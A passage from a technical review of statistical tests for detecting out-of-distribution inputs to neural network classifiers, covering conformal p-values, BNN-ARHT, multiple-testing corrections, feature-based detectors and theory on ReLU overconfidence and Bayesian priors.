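The Z-test also does not detect ambiguity reliably. If the averages are 0.52 and 0.48 and the standard deviations across passes are only 0.01, Z is 8.9 and the method accepts the leading class, even though it is barely more likely than the other. The passes may well vary this little when a network has correctly learned that a digit is ambiguous. The test rejects a near-tie only if the passes vary too much to establish which class is more likely.

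Confusing ambiguous inputs with OOD inputs is a common problem. Mukhoti and colleagues reviewed a sample of recent papers and found that many used only the softmax confidence, or the confidence or entropy of an averaged prediction, as an OOD score, without addressing this confusion. Only two of the papers examined mutual information with deep ensembles, which is at least meant to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. The Z-test does not separate them, because a low Z-score can come from means that are close together or from a large spread.

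Rejecting both kinds of input is fine when every rejected input gets the same treatment and a wrong answer is much worse than a rejection. For example, a mail-sorting machine can send letters with uncertain readings to a clerk, who will deal with both a smudged 7 and a sticker that isn't a digit. Similarly, a vehicle can slow down whenever its classifier is uncertain about what is ahead. Even in these cases, the test doesn't reject the car that the network confidently misreads.

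Ambiguous inputs need to be separated from unfamiliar ones when the two call for different responses. A team that collects rejected images to find classes missing from its training set would waste effort on smudged digits, and labelling more of them wouldn't make later ones less ambiguous. A hospital may want to send an ambiguous scan to a second reader and a scan from an unfamiliar machine to the engineers. Anyone monitoring a system's inputs for a change of source needs to know how often the system flags ordinary ones, which requires a test whose null hypothesis is that the input is in-distribution.

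## Mathematical analysis: testing an input against in-distribution data

The null hypothesis is now that the input comes from the same source as the calibration set. To test this, we compute a suspicion score for each input and count how many calibration examples score at least as high as the new input. The score can come from a probabilistic network or an ordinary one.

### Ranking a score among calibration scores

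Take any score that is higher for more suspicious inputs, and compute it for m calibration examples and for the new input. The conformal p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (m + 1)

If m = 999 and 11 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, p = 12/1,000 = 0.012. The test flags the input at the 5% level but not at the 1% level.

The formula follows from exchangeability, which means that the order of the examples carries no information. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If the new input is in-distribution, someone who received all 1,000 scores in a shuffled list could only guess which one was new. The new score is therefore equally likely to be the highest, the second highest, and so on down to the lowest. A p-value of 0.012 or less means that it ranks among the top 12, and the probability of this is 12 in 1,000.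 In general, for an in-distribution input,

P(p ≤ k/(m + 1)) = k/(m + 1)

when there are no ties. Ties can only lower the probability, because a calibration score equal to the new one raises the p-value.

The 1 in the numerator counts the new input. Without it, an input that outscored every calibration example would have a p-value of 0 and fail the test at any level. The smallest possible p-value is 1/(m + 1), so a test at the 5% level needs at least 19 calibration examples, and a test at the 0.1% level needs at least 999.

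Vladimir Vovk and others developed conformal inference, the theory behind these tests, and several researchers later used it to find outliers. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) then analyzed what happens when many tests share one calibration set. The formula for a conformal p-value has not changed since. *ConfHit* (2026), which adapts conformal p-values to generative design, gives it for any score trained independently of the calibration data.

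The test statistic can be the spread between passes, mutual information, or 1 minus the maximum softmax score. The Z-score for the leading class can also be used, with low values treated as suspicious. Correlation between classes is not a problem here because it affects calibration examples and new inputs in the same way.

A probabilistic network must make the same number of passes for every input, as with the Z-test. One can use the same sets of weights for all inputs, as an ensemble does, or draw new weights for each input. Using one batch of draws for the whole calibration set and another for all later inputs breaks exchangeability, because an unusual batch shifts all the calibration scores together. This shift is probably negligible with hundreds of passes, but may not be with five. Extra passes don't enlarge the calibration set, so fifty images with 200 passes each still give m = 50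 and a smallest possible p-value of about 0.02.

Exchangeability fails more seriously if the calibration set includes training images. A network usually fits these better than new ones, so their scores are too low and new in-distribution inputs look unusual by comparison. Choosing the score on the calibration set causes a milder form of this problem. Exchangeability can also fail because the data change over time. If a hospital collected its calibration scans last year and has since adjusted the scanner, the null hypothesis may be false for every new scan. Additional rejections would then be correct, although the doctors may regard all of these scans as ordinary.

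### What the false alarm guarantee covers

The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets. A user has only one calibration set, and its highest scores may happen to be unusually low or high. The false alarm rate for that set is then fixed but unknown. For a test at level α and a score without ties, Bates and colleagues use an earlier result that this rate follows a beta distribution,

false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, m + 1 − ℓ)

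where ℓ is (m + 1)α rounded down. The table gives the range that contains the rate for 95% of calibration sets.

| Calibration examples | Test at the 5% level | Test at the 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 1.7% to 10.0% | 0.03% to 3.7% |
| 999 | 3.7% to 6.4% | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 9,999 | 4.6% to 5.4% | 0.8% to 1.2% |

The relative error depends mainly on mα, which is roughly the number of calibration examples beyond the threshold. A test at the 1% level therefore needs about five times as many calibration examples as a test at the 5% level to reach the same relative error.

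Bates and colleagues also construct larger p-values to protect users who draw an unlucky calibration set. The user picks a small probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the adjusted p-values are valid at every level simultaneously. With 1,000 calibration examples and δ = 0.1, one version of the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to 0.038, the smallest possible value from 0.001 to 0.0046, and the 0.012 in the example to about 0.020. With these larger p-values, the test catches fewer OOD inputs.

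The guarantee also averages over inputs. For a digit classifier, a test with an overall false alarm rate of 5% might flag 1% of the 1s and 15% of the 8s. If this matters, one can compare each input only with calibration examples of its own class, but the true class is unknown at prediction time. Dividing 999 examples among ten classes also leaves about 100 for each.

The guarantee does not cover the power to detect OOD inputs. A detector that ignored the input and returned a random number would have valid p-values, but at the 5% level it would detect only 5% of OOD inputs. The test also misses the car that a pet classifier confidently labels a cat, because the car's low spread gives it a large p-value. Calibration sets the correct threshold for any score, but the test's power comes entirely from the score.

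*A Statistical Framework for Efficient Out of Distribution Detection* (Haroush, Frostig et al., 2021) argues from a classical result by Allan Birnbaum that no test can be the most powerful against every kind of OOD input. Any reasonable score detects some OOD source better than its competitors do. The paper suggests maintaining a set of specialised detectors and adding new ones as new kinds of OOD input appear. P-values make this easier because they put scores with different units on a common scale.

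### BNN-ARHT: a test on average features

The scores so far summarise a network's final output, which has only as many numbers as there are classes. A hidden layer produces a longer list of numbers for each input, its feature vector, which may show that an input is unusual even when the class probabilities look normal. Chan, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Uncertainty Estimation via High-Dimensional Testing on Latent Representations*, apply a significance test to the feature vectors of a Bayesian network. Their method, BNN-ARHT, works as follows:

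1. Train a Bayesian network on in-distribution data.
2. Draw s sets of weights for each training example and compute a feature vector with each set. This gives n₁ vectors in total, with mean x̄₁.
3. Draw n₂ sets of weights for the new input. This gives n₂ vectors with mean x̄₂.
4. Measure the distance between x̄₁ and x̄₂ relative to the variation among the vectors.
5. Convert the distance into a p-value, and flag the input if the p-value is low enough.

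Their settings were s = 5 and n₂ = 300. For a training set of 60,000 images, n₁ would be 300,000.

For a single feature, the natural statistic is the squared difference between the two means divided by its estimated variance. Hotelling's T-squared statistic extends this to many correlated features, replacing the variance with a covariance matrix S. The pooled estimate of S is

S = (1/(n₁ + n₂ − 2)) · Σₖ Σⱼ (xₖⱼ − x̄ₖ)(xₖⱼ − x̄ₖ)ᵀ

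where k is 1 for training vectors and 2 for vectors of the new input. The regularised statistic is

RHT(λ) = (n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂)) · (x̄₁ − x̄₂)ᵀ (S + λI)⁻¹ (x̄₁ − x̄₂)

Here I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive number. Setting λ to 0 gives the classical statistic, up to a constant factor in some versions.

Adding λ makes the inverse stable. S has one eigenvalue for each independent direction in feature space, equal to the estimated variance in that direction, and the inverse divides by these eigenvalues. With d features and n vectors in total, some eigenvalues of S are zero when d is larger than n − 2, so the inverse doesn't exist. When d is only slightly smaller than n − 2, the inverse exists, but some eigenvalues are far too small by chance, and dividing by them amplifies noise. Adding λ to every eigenvalue keeps them all at or above λ. With λ = 0.01, the squared difference in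 a direction with an estimated variance of 0.0001 is multiplied by 99 instead of 10,000, while the multiplier for a direction with a variance of 1 only falls from 1 to 0.99.

Li, Aue and colleagues (2016), in *An adaptable generalization of Hotelling's T^2 test in high dimension*, worked out how this statistic behaves when the two groups have equal means and both d and n are large. Subtracting its expected value and dividing by its standard deviation gives

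ARHT(λ) = √d · (RHT(λ)/d − Θ₁) / √(2Θ₂)

To write the two corrections compactly, let γ = d/n, let t₁ and t₂ be the traces of (S + λI)⁻¹ and (S + λI)⁻² divided by d, and let a = 1 − λt₁. Then

Θ₁ = a/(1 − γa)

Θ₂ = a/(1 − γa)³ − λ(t₁ − λt₂)/(1 − γa)⁴

When λ is 0 and there are far more vectors than features, Θ₁ and Θ₂ both equal 1. RHT then follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and variance 2d, which is why the formula contains √d and 2. Under Li and colleagues' conditions, ARHT approaches a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.645 is significant at the 5% level.

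For each input, Chan and colleagues set λ to 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1, whichever should give the most power according to a formula from Li and colleagues. The original "adaptable" test instead combines the statistics for several values of λ into a single test.

High dimension doesn't seem to be a problem when the training set is large. Chan and colleagues tried between 8 and 128 features. With 128 features and 300,300 vectors, γ is about 0.0004, and S would be stable without much regularisation unless some features barely vary or duplicate one another. The correction matters more for small training sets. Fifty training images would give 250 vectors and the new input another 300, so γ would be 0.23.

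### A null hypothesis that ordinary inputs violate

The null hypothesis of BNN-ARHT is that the new input's mean feature vector equals the mean over all training examples. There is no reason to expect an in-distribution input to satisfy this. A network trained to recognise digits learns features that separate the ten classes, so a typical 3 has features close to those of other 3s and some distance from the average over all digits. Even with a single class, images differ, so an individual image almost never has exactly average features.

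A simplified case with 64 independent features illustrates the size of the problem. Each feature has a standard deviation of 1 between images and 0.3 between passes on the same image, so each diagonal entry of S is about 1 + 0.09 = 1.09. With λ = 0.01 and n₂ = 300, the average RHT per feature for an ordinary image is about 300 × 1/1.10 ≈ 272, whereas it would be about 1 under the null hypothesis. ARHT is then about 1,550, so the test would flag practically every in-distribution image at the 5% level or any other commonly used level.

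ARHT again depends on the number of passes, and would be about 150 for the same image with 30 passes instead of 300. More passes give a more precise estimate of the image's own mean features, which makes their difference from the training mean clearer. The formula treats the 300 vectors as independent observations from the new source, but they all describe one image, so the sample size for testing whether that image comes from the training source is 1.

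The statistic wouldn't follow a standard normal distribution even for an image with exactly average features. Passes on one image vary much less than training images do, so the two groups have very different covariances, and x̄₂ would lie closer to the training mean than the theory predicts. In the example, ARHT would be about −5. Li and colleagues derive the normal distribution for two independent samples with a common covariance matrix and sizes that grow in proportion. They say their procedure still applies when the covariances differ, but that is little help when one sample consists of repeated passes on one image and the sample sizes differ by a factor of a thousand. *An Improvement on the Hotelling T^2 Test* (2022) proposes a different way to stabilise S, which appears to outperform the method of Li and colleagues in simulations, but it has the same limits here because an ordinary image's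 features still differ from the average, however well S is estimated.

A p-value from BNN-ARHT is therefore very small for almost any input and gives little indication of how often the test flags in-distribution inputs. Chan and colleagues evaluate their method with AUROC and a similar measure based on precision, neither of which would reveal this problem. They also describe ARHT as a distance between the input and the in-distribution data, which is a more defensible interpretation. With n₂ and λ fixed, ARHT ranks inputs by a regularised form of the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point is from a mean relative to the variation in each direction. Changing n₂ multiplies every distance by nearly the same factor, which fits their finding that performance hardly changed with the number of passes.

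ARHT can still give a valid p-value if it is used as a score. One computes the score for held-out in-distribution images and applies the conformal formula. Large values don't invalidate the p-value, because the held-out images have them too. However, a single training mean may still be a poor reference point. If the classes form clusters around the edge of feature space, an OOD input in the empty middle is closer to the overall mean than any in-distribution input, so it gets the least anomalous score. Measuring the distance to the nearest class mean would avoid this.

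### Testing many inputs at once

A detector runs many tests, so false alarms add up. If it tests five in-distribution inputs independently at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 23%. If five inputs have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.04 and 0.30, testing each at the 5% level flags the first four.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With five tests, a p-value must be at or below 0.05/5 = 0.01 to be significant, and only the smallest one is. The correction keeps the probability of one or more false alarms to at most 5%, which is a strict requirement when there are thousands of inputs.

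The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged inputs that are in-distribution. It sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most kα/K, and flags the inputs with the first k p-values. In the example, the fourth p-value, 0.04, equals its threshold of 4 × 0.05/5, so the procedure flags four inputs.

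Chan and colleagues say that they use Benjamini–Hochberg, but the formula printed in their paper has an additional factor in the denominator:

p ≤ kα/(K·H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/K

This is the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter variant that remains valid however the p-values depend on each other. For five tests, H is 2.28, and the procedure flags one input.

| p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
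|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.0044 |
| 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.0088 |
| 0.021 | 0.010 | 0.030 | 0.0131 |
| 0.040 | 0.010 | 0.040 | 0.0175 |
| 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.0219 |
| **Inputs flagged** | **1** | **4** | **1** |

The factor grows slowly with the number of tests and reaches 9.8 for 10,000 inputs. The choice between the two procedures can therefore change the threshold by a factor of about ten, but it doesn't affect AUROC. Neither procedure can correct invalid p-values. If almost every in-distribution input has a p-value near zero, as in the simplified example for BNN-ARHT, both will flag almost everything.

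Conformal p-values don't need the extra factor, even though they depend on each other. They all use the same calibration set, so a set with unusually low scores makes every p-value smaller. Bates and colleagues prove that this dependence is positive in a sense that lets Benjamini–Hochberg still control the false discovery rate, again on average over calibration sets. The actual rate is then at most α times the share of inputs that are in-distribution. If half of the inputs are OOD, for example, a nominal rate of 5% gives an actual rate of at most 2.5%. Bates and colleagues also show that a known correction, which estimates this share, can make the test less strict while still controlling the false discovery rate.

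Other ways of combining p-values are less robust. Fisher's method adds up the logarithms of all the p-values to test whether a group contains any OOD inputs. Bates and colleagues calculate that a test with a nominal error rate of 5% has an actual error rate of 20.5% when there are three times as many test inputs as calibration examples, although adjusting the critical value fixes this.

Controlling the false discovery rate addresses the problem of rare OOD inputs, but it needs a large calibration set. In the earlier example of 100 OOD inputs among 10,000, Benjamini–Hochberg would need a p-value threshold much lower than 5%. With 999 calibration examples, no p-value can be below 0.001, and at that value the procedure flags nothing unless at least 200 inputs share it. A score that separates the two groups perfectly would give that p-value to the 100 OOD inputs and only about 10 ordinary ones,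 so the procedure would usually flag nothing. The OOD inputs could typically pass only with roughly 1,900 calibration examples, or more if the score is imperfect.

### Tests on the features of an ordinary network

A test against in-distribution data doesn't require a probabilistic network, because the variation that matters is between inputs. Haroush and colleagues test the features of an ordinary image classifier that runs once. The network has many layers, and each layer contains channels, which are grids of numbers that respond to a particular pattern in different parts of the image. Their detector, MaSF, combines the evidence in stages:

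1. For each channel, take the maximum over the grid and compare it with the maxima for training images of one class. Both unusually high and unusually low values give a small p-value.
2. Within each layer, combine the channels with the Simes statistic. This multiplies the i-th smallest of the K p-values by K/i and takes the lowest result, so a few very unusual channels are enough to produce a strong signal.
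3. Convert the result into a p-value for the layer, using training images.
4. Combine the layers with Fisher's statistic, −2 Σ log q, where q is the p-value of each layer. This responds to moderate evidence spread over many layers.
5. Compare the final number with its values for held-out images of the class.

The p-values in the early stages needn't be valid, because the last step uses the result of the earlier calculations only as a score, which it compares with the scores of held-out images. This comparison corrects for computing the p-values from images that the network trained on, and for the strong dependence between layers, which all process the same picture. The standard table for Fisher's statistic assumes independence, so it would give the wrong threshold.

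The procedure gives a p-value for each class. One way to use these p-values is to test whether the image comes from any known class, flagging it if the largest p-value is at most α. Haroush and colleagues prove that this keeps the false alarm rate at or below α. The actual rate may be well below α, because an in-distribution image that doesn't fit its own class can still avoid being flagged if it happens to resemble another. OOD images also go undetected if they resemble just one class.

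The alternative is to test only the class that the network predicts. This is a different null hypothesis, and rejecting it means that the image is either OOD or misclassified. Because the network has already used the image to choose the class, the usual level no longer applies. The probability that an in-distribution image fails the test is at most

α · P(prediction correct) + P(prediction wrong)

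With α = 0.05, the bound on the false-alarm rate is 9.75% for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 33.5% for one with 70% accuracy. Some of these alarms usefully catch wrong answers, but they are still false alarms for OOD detection.

MaSF uses the predicted class. Across 18 combinations of network, training data and OOD data, it detected an average of 96.4% of OOD images at a false alarm rate of 5%, compared with 46.7% for the maximum softmax score. The best single-layer version detected 64.7%, which suggests that much of the gain comes from combining layers. For these results, Haroush and colleagues estimated the p-values from training images only, to match the conditions of earlier work, and set the threshold on in-distribution test images. They acknowledge that this loses the guarantee, and report that a valid version with held-out images performed similarly.

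On a small network designed for mobile devices, one pass took 12.4 milliseconds and computing the MaSF statistics took another 11.6. MaSF therefore adds about as much time as one more pass, whereas BNN-ARHT needs 300 passes per input.

*p-DkNN* (Dziedzic, Rabanser and colleagues, 2022) also tests the hidden layers of an ordinary network, but reverses the null hypothesis. For each layer, the method finds the k held-out examples whose features are nearest to those of the input. It groups these neighbours by class and compares the classes' average distances from the input, first with an analysis of variance, which tests whether all the averages are equal, and then with t-tests between pairs of classes. It combines the layers by averaging their p-values and doubling the result, which is valid however the layers depend on each other. If no class is significantly closer than the others, the method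 makes no prediction.

Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore means accepting the input, as in the Z-test on the leading class. Dziedzic and colleagues present this as a safety feature, because a type I error then means wrongly accepting an input. But the t-tests only limit how often equal average distances are mistaken for unequal ones, and an OOD input can easily be closer to one class than to the others. It's also doubtful that the distances to the k nearest neighbours behave like the independent random samples a t-test assumes, because the method selects the smallest distances.

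The full *p-DkNN* method adds a second check for inputs that are clearly nearest to one class and yet far from all of them. It rejects an input that lies too far outside the convex hull of the predicted class, the smallest convex region that contains all of that class's examples. In an experiment with three clusters of points in a plane, the maximum softmax score accepted 100% of the OOD points far off to one side. *p-DkNN* accepted none, but every rejection came from the convex hull check. For points between the clusters, where no class is clearly nearest, the significance tests accounted for 53% of the rejections. The hull check uses a distance threshold set in advance and has no p-value of its own.

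A strict version of the method falsely rejected 10% of ordinary MNIST digits, although the network classifies about 99% of them correctly. Dziedzic and colleagues loosened the procedure by giving the later layers more weight, and for some comparisons they also searched for neighbours among the training examples. These adjustments are sensible for a score, but they make the nominal significance level even less connected to an error rate.

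### A Bayes factor from refitting a generative model

A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs themselves and assigns each input a likelihood. A low likelihood seems like an obvious sign of an OOD input, but such models sometimes give OOD images higher likelihoods than in-distribution ones. In 2021, Kim, Shin and Kim, in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models*, proposed comparing two likelihoods for the same image. The null hypothesis uses the parameters θ₀ fitted to the training data, and the alternative uses the parameters θ₁ that one would get by adding the new image to the training data and fitting again. The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the likelihoods, which is called a Bayes factor:

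score = log L(θ₁ | x) − log L(θ₀ | x)

An image that resembles many training images hardly changes the fit, so its score is close to zero. An unfamiliar image shifts the parameters further, towards values that fit it better.

Retraining the model for every new image would be far too slow, so Kim and colleagues estimate the change from the slope and curvature of the likelihood. If g is the gradient of the new image's log-likelihood and H is the average curvature of the training loss, then with n training images the parameters change by approximately H⁻¹g/n. The score is therefore approximately gᵀH⁻¹g/n. This has the same form as Hotelling's statistic, with a gradient in place of the difference between means. The inverse is again a problem, because most eigenvalues of H are close to zero and some are negative. The method keeps only the 20 or 30 largest eigenvalues instead of adding a constant.

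"Locally most powerful" means only that, among all alternatives with parameters very close to θ₀, this alternative makes the Bayes factor most likely to exceed a given threshold. An OOD source may correspond to parameters far from θ₀, in which case the result has no bearing on how well the test works.

The Bayesian interpretation is also limited because the first-order score is never negative. The alternative hypothesis is fitted using the new image, so it fits that image at least as well as the null hypothesis does. With the equal prior odds that Kim and colleagues assume, every image would therefore come out at least as likely to be OOD as in-distribution. In practice, they set the threshold at a percentile of the training-set scores, chosen to give the desired false alarm rate. The model has already been fitted to those images, so new in-distribution images may score higher and cause more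 false alarms than intended. Using scores from a held-out calibration set would fix this, as it would for the other methods.

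## Theory and simulation: does disagreement grow away from the training data?

A calibration set can give a test on spread the right false alarm rate, but the test catches OOD inputs only if the passes disagree more on them than on familiar inputs. Nobody can check this for every possible OOD input. Researchers can, however, derive how a network behaves far from its training data, and simulate data from a known source to see where the passes disagree.

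### A ReLU network far from its data

Many networks use ReLU units, which leave a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches between the two states, the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions, and each region has its own matrix V and vector a:

f(x) = Vx + a

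Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, studied the effect of multiplying an input x by larger and larger numbers. The scaled input eventually enters, and never leaves, a region where every logit changes at a constant rate. The fastest-growing logit then exceeds the others by an increasing margin, and its softmax probability approaches 1. For example, suppose that one of two logits rises by 0.3 per unit of distance and the other by 0.1. Ignoring the constant terms, the gap is 2 after 10 units, which gives a top probability of 0.88. After 50 units, the gap is 10 and the probability is 0.99995.

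The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no region has a matrix V with two identical rows. Two logits with identical rows would rise at the same rate and never move further apart. Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. If all the logits are divided by a constant, a common way to make softmax less confident, the network still reaches the same confidence a little further out.

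The more restrictive condition is that inputs can be arbitrarily large. This may be roughly true of some sensor readings, but pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It explains confident answers to extreme inputs, but a photograph of a car has pixel values in the same range as a photograph of a cat, so the theorem doesn't predict how a network will respond to the car.

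Whether a classifier is highly confident far from the training data depends on its architecture. In a radial basis function (RBF) network, each unit's response fades to zero as the input moves away from one training example. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so all classes get about the same probability. Hein and colleagues give a formula for the distance at which this happens. With two classes, a decay rate of 1 and output weights that differ between the classes by 10 in total, both probabilities lie between 0.49 and 0.51 once the nearest training example is 2.5 units away.

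The theorem on ReLU networks describes a single network, but it also constrains a set of passes. With two classes, each pass eventually gives class 1 a probability of either 0 or 1. If a share q of the passes gives it 1, the standard deviation across passes is √(q(1 − q)). This is 0.5 if the passes split evenly and 0 if they all predict the same class.

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, generalize this point. They argue that as one input feature grows without limit, the uncertainty of a ReLU classifier settles at a fixed level, whether measured by the maximum softmax score, entropy, variance or mutual information. They extend the result to ensembles and variational methods, and conclude that these can't reliably detect OOD inputs. Their conclusion seems somewhat too strong, because the fixed level could be high. An ensemble of 20 networks that splits ten against ten has the largest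 possible spread at any distance. But the spread then depends on the input's direction and no longer on its distance, and nothing in the training data ensures an even split.

### What a distribution over the weights repairs

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, asked whether random weights would prevent the high confidence far from the data. They consider a ReLU network with two classes and a single logit, and give its weights a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ. They also approximate the network as a linear function of its weights. The logit for input x then has a mean m(x) and a variance v(x), and a standard approximation gives the confidence of the averaged prediction as

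σ( |m(x)| / √(1 + πv(x)/8) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Far from the data, m(x) grows in proportion to the distance, and so does the standard deviation √v(x). Their ratio therefore approaches a constant, and the confidence stays below 1. If only the last layer has random weights, the quantity inside σ is in the limit at most

‖μ‖ / √((π/8) · λ_min(Σ))

where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix. The bound is finite as long as the weights vary at least a little in every direction. A similar bound holds when all the layers have random weights.

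Suppose the logit for a training input has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and both grow in proportion to the input's scale. When the input is ten times as large, the ordinary network has a logit of 20 and a confidence of practically 1. The averaged confidence is 0.96 and stays there at larger scales. Averaging therefore limits the confidence but doesn't bring it down to one half, the value for complete uncertainty.

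An upper limit on confidence is not enough to detect OOD inputs. In the example, the averaged confidence is 0.84 for the training input and higher for the distant input, so the distant input still looks more familiar. If only the last layer has random weights and the network has no bias terms, this happens along every straight line out from the origin. Detection then works only if OOD inputs lie in directions where the weights are especially uncertain.

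A wider distribution lowers the limit. If the standard deviation in the example were 10 instead of 1, the limit would be 0.58. Kristiadi and colleagues control the width through the variance of the prior, but a large prior variance also makes the network less confident about ordinary inputs. They choose a variance that balances high confidence on validation data against low confidence on images of random noise.

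The test far from the training data used noise images multiplied by 100, which takes the pixel values well outside their normal range. On four two-class problems, a network with random last-layer weights reached AUROCs between 93.6% and 99.8%, compared with 0.2% to 50.5% for the ordinary network. The prior variance was chosen using noise that differs from the test noise mainly in scale, so these figures are probably optimistic for other kinds of OOD input. On ten classes of digits, which the theorem doesn't cover, the same method had an average confidence of 99.9% on noise multiplied by 2,000 and an AUROC of only 9.6%. Using random, correlated weights in all layers gave an AUROC of 97.3%.

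These results concern the confidence of the average, whereas a test on spread uses the differences between passes, which can behave quite differently. In the same example, logits with mean 2 and standard deviation 1 give probabilities with a standard deviation of about 0.12 across passes. Far from the training data, about 97.7% of the passes give the leading class a probability of 1 and the rest give it 0, so the standard deviation is about 0.15. The spread of the probabilities barely changes, even though the variance of the logit grows without limit.

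If the mean of the logit is 4 instead of 2, the spread falls from about 0.03 at the training input to 0.006 far away, because nearly every pass ends up on the same side of the decision boundary. A test that flags high spread would then rate the distant input as more familiar than the training input.

One could avoid this by measuring the spread of the logits before softmax compresses them. In the example, moving the input a hundred times farther away makes their standard deviation a hundred times larger. But this statistic partly measures the size of the input, and an unusual input can be small.

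In a follow-up, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) address the ceiling itself. In a finite ReLU network, the variance of the logit grows with the square of the distance, so its standard deviation grows only as fast as the mean. With infinitely many ReLU features, the variance grows with the cube. Adding the cube of the scaling factor to the variance in the first example lowers the confidence to 0.58 at a hundred times the distance and to 0.51 at ten thousand times. The method adds such features to an already trained network with little extra computation and without affecting its predictions near the data. This guarantees uncertainty far from the data, but not for OOD inputs that lie between the training examples.

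### The prior over functions

These problems may not come only from approximating the true posterior over the weights with a normal distribution. D'Angelo and Henning (2021) argue in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* that even exact inference does not guarantee that the passes will disagree wherever data are missing.

They start with a model that allows only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If the data come from g, enough observations rule out h. All the passes then use g and agree everywhere, even where no data have ever been collected. Bayesian inference has worked perfectly, but the spread carries no information about which inputs are familiar. Disagreement can reveal unfamiliar inputs only if the prior contains many functions that agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. A network's architecture and the prior over its weights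 together determine these functions.

A Gaussian process makes this precise. It is a probability distribution over functions, and a kernel k(x, x′) specifies how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. Bayesian networks with suitable priors turn into Gaussian processes as their hidden layers become infinitely wide, and for regression, where the output is a number instead of a class, one can then compute the posterior exactly. The variance at an input x is

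k(x, x) − Σᵢ βᵢ(x) · k(x, xᵢ)

where the xᵢ are the training inputs and the βᵢ depend on x and on the data. The first term is the prior variance, and the sum is the part that the data remove.

The RBF kernel k depends only on the distance between two inputs and shrinks quickly as that distance grows. The prior variance is therefore the same everywhere, and training points reduce the variance only near them. The posterior variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the training data's density, so it is higher where training data are sparse, as an OOD detector needs.

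A simple linear model behaves very differently. Let y = wx plus noise, where w has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. There are 11 training points, all at x = 3 or x = −3. Each of them adds x² = 9 to the precision of w, which is 1 divided by its variance, so the posterior variance is

1/(1 + 11 × 9) = 0.01

The variance of the prediction wx is therefore 0.01x². The table compares it with the variance of a Gaussian process fitted to 6 points at x = 3 and 5 at x = −3. The process has an RBF kernel with a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1.

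| Input | Training data there? | Variance, linear model | Variance, RBF kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | No | 0 | 1.00 |
| x = 1 | No | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| x = 3 | Yes | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| x = 10 | No | 1 | 1.00 |

Both columns come from exact Bayesian inference on the same inputs. A detector based on the linear model flags x = 10 but scores every input between −3 and 3 as more familiar than the training data. At x = 0 all the passes give the same output, and neither more passes nor more data at the same two places would change this, because the prior contains only lines through the origin. Adding an intercept with a prior variance of 1 raises the variance at 0 to only 0.08, about half the variance at the training points.

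D'Angelo and Henning find that ReLU networks lack the properties that make the RBF kernel suitable for out-of-distribution detection. The prior variance of an infinitely wide ReLU network varies across the input space, and its kernel doesn't behave like a measure of distance. On two clusters of points in a plane, its uncertainty followed the data visibly less well than that of the RBF kernel. Finite networks gave similar results when D'Angelo and Henning sampled the weights with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which comes close to the true posterior, so crude approximations are unlikely to be the main cause of the mismatch. In another experiment, two different priors over the weights of the same network both fitted the data well but gave vastly different uncertainties away from it.

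They also argue that good generalization can conflict with detection. Someone who knows that a signal repeats can choose a kernel that contains only periodic functions. In their simulation, this halved the error on held-out data, from 0.029 with an RBF kernel to 0.014. But the periodic model also continues the pattern confidently into regions without data, so its uncertainty, unlike the RBF model's, no longer shows where the data lie.

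### When agreement away from the data is justified

Much of this argument shows only that detection isn't guaranteed to work, not that it fails. The model with two functions is far more limited than a neural network, which can represent a huge variety of functions that fit the same data. Kristiadi and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by David MacKay in which the uncertainty of Bayesian networks was naturally high where there was no training data. D'Angelo and Henning themselves show that networks with cosine activation functions behave much like the RBF kernel on low-dimensional problems. A network can therefore be designed to behave as desired, although they warn that the analogy between variance and data density probably doesn't hold for high-dimensional inputs.

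A Bayesian could also defend the linear model. If y really equals wx plus noise, the noise-free value at x = 0 is 0 for every w, so that value is certain. The same defence applies to the periodic model if the signal really is periodic. In both cases, agreement between passes correctly indicates that the answer is reliable, even though the input is unfamiliar.

This defence works if the test is meant to decide whether to trust an answer and the assumptions hold outside the training data. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether the inputs have changed. It also doesn't cover inputs for which no answer is right, such as the car given to the pet classifier, because no prior can justify agreement on "cat".

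D'Angelo and Henning suggest drawing random inputs, favouring those for which the network has low uncertainty, and checking whether they resemble the training data. This doesn't require a list of OOD datasets. In the linear example, most of these inputs would come from around x = 0, which would reveal the problem. Sampling would be much harder for images, but even one confidently accepted image that looks like nothing in the training set would be informative.

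### Testing regions where the outcomes are known

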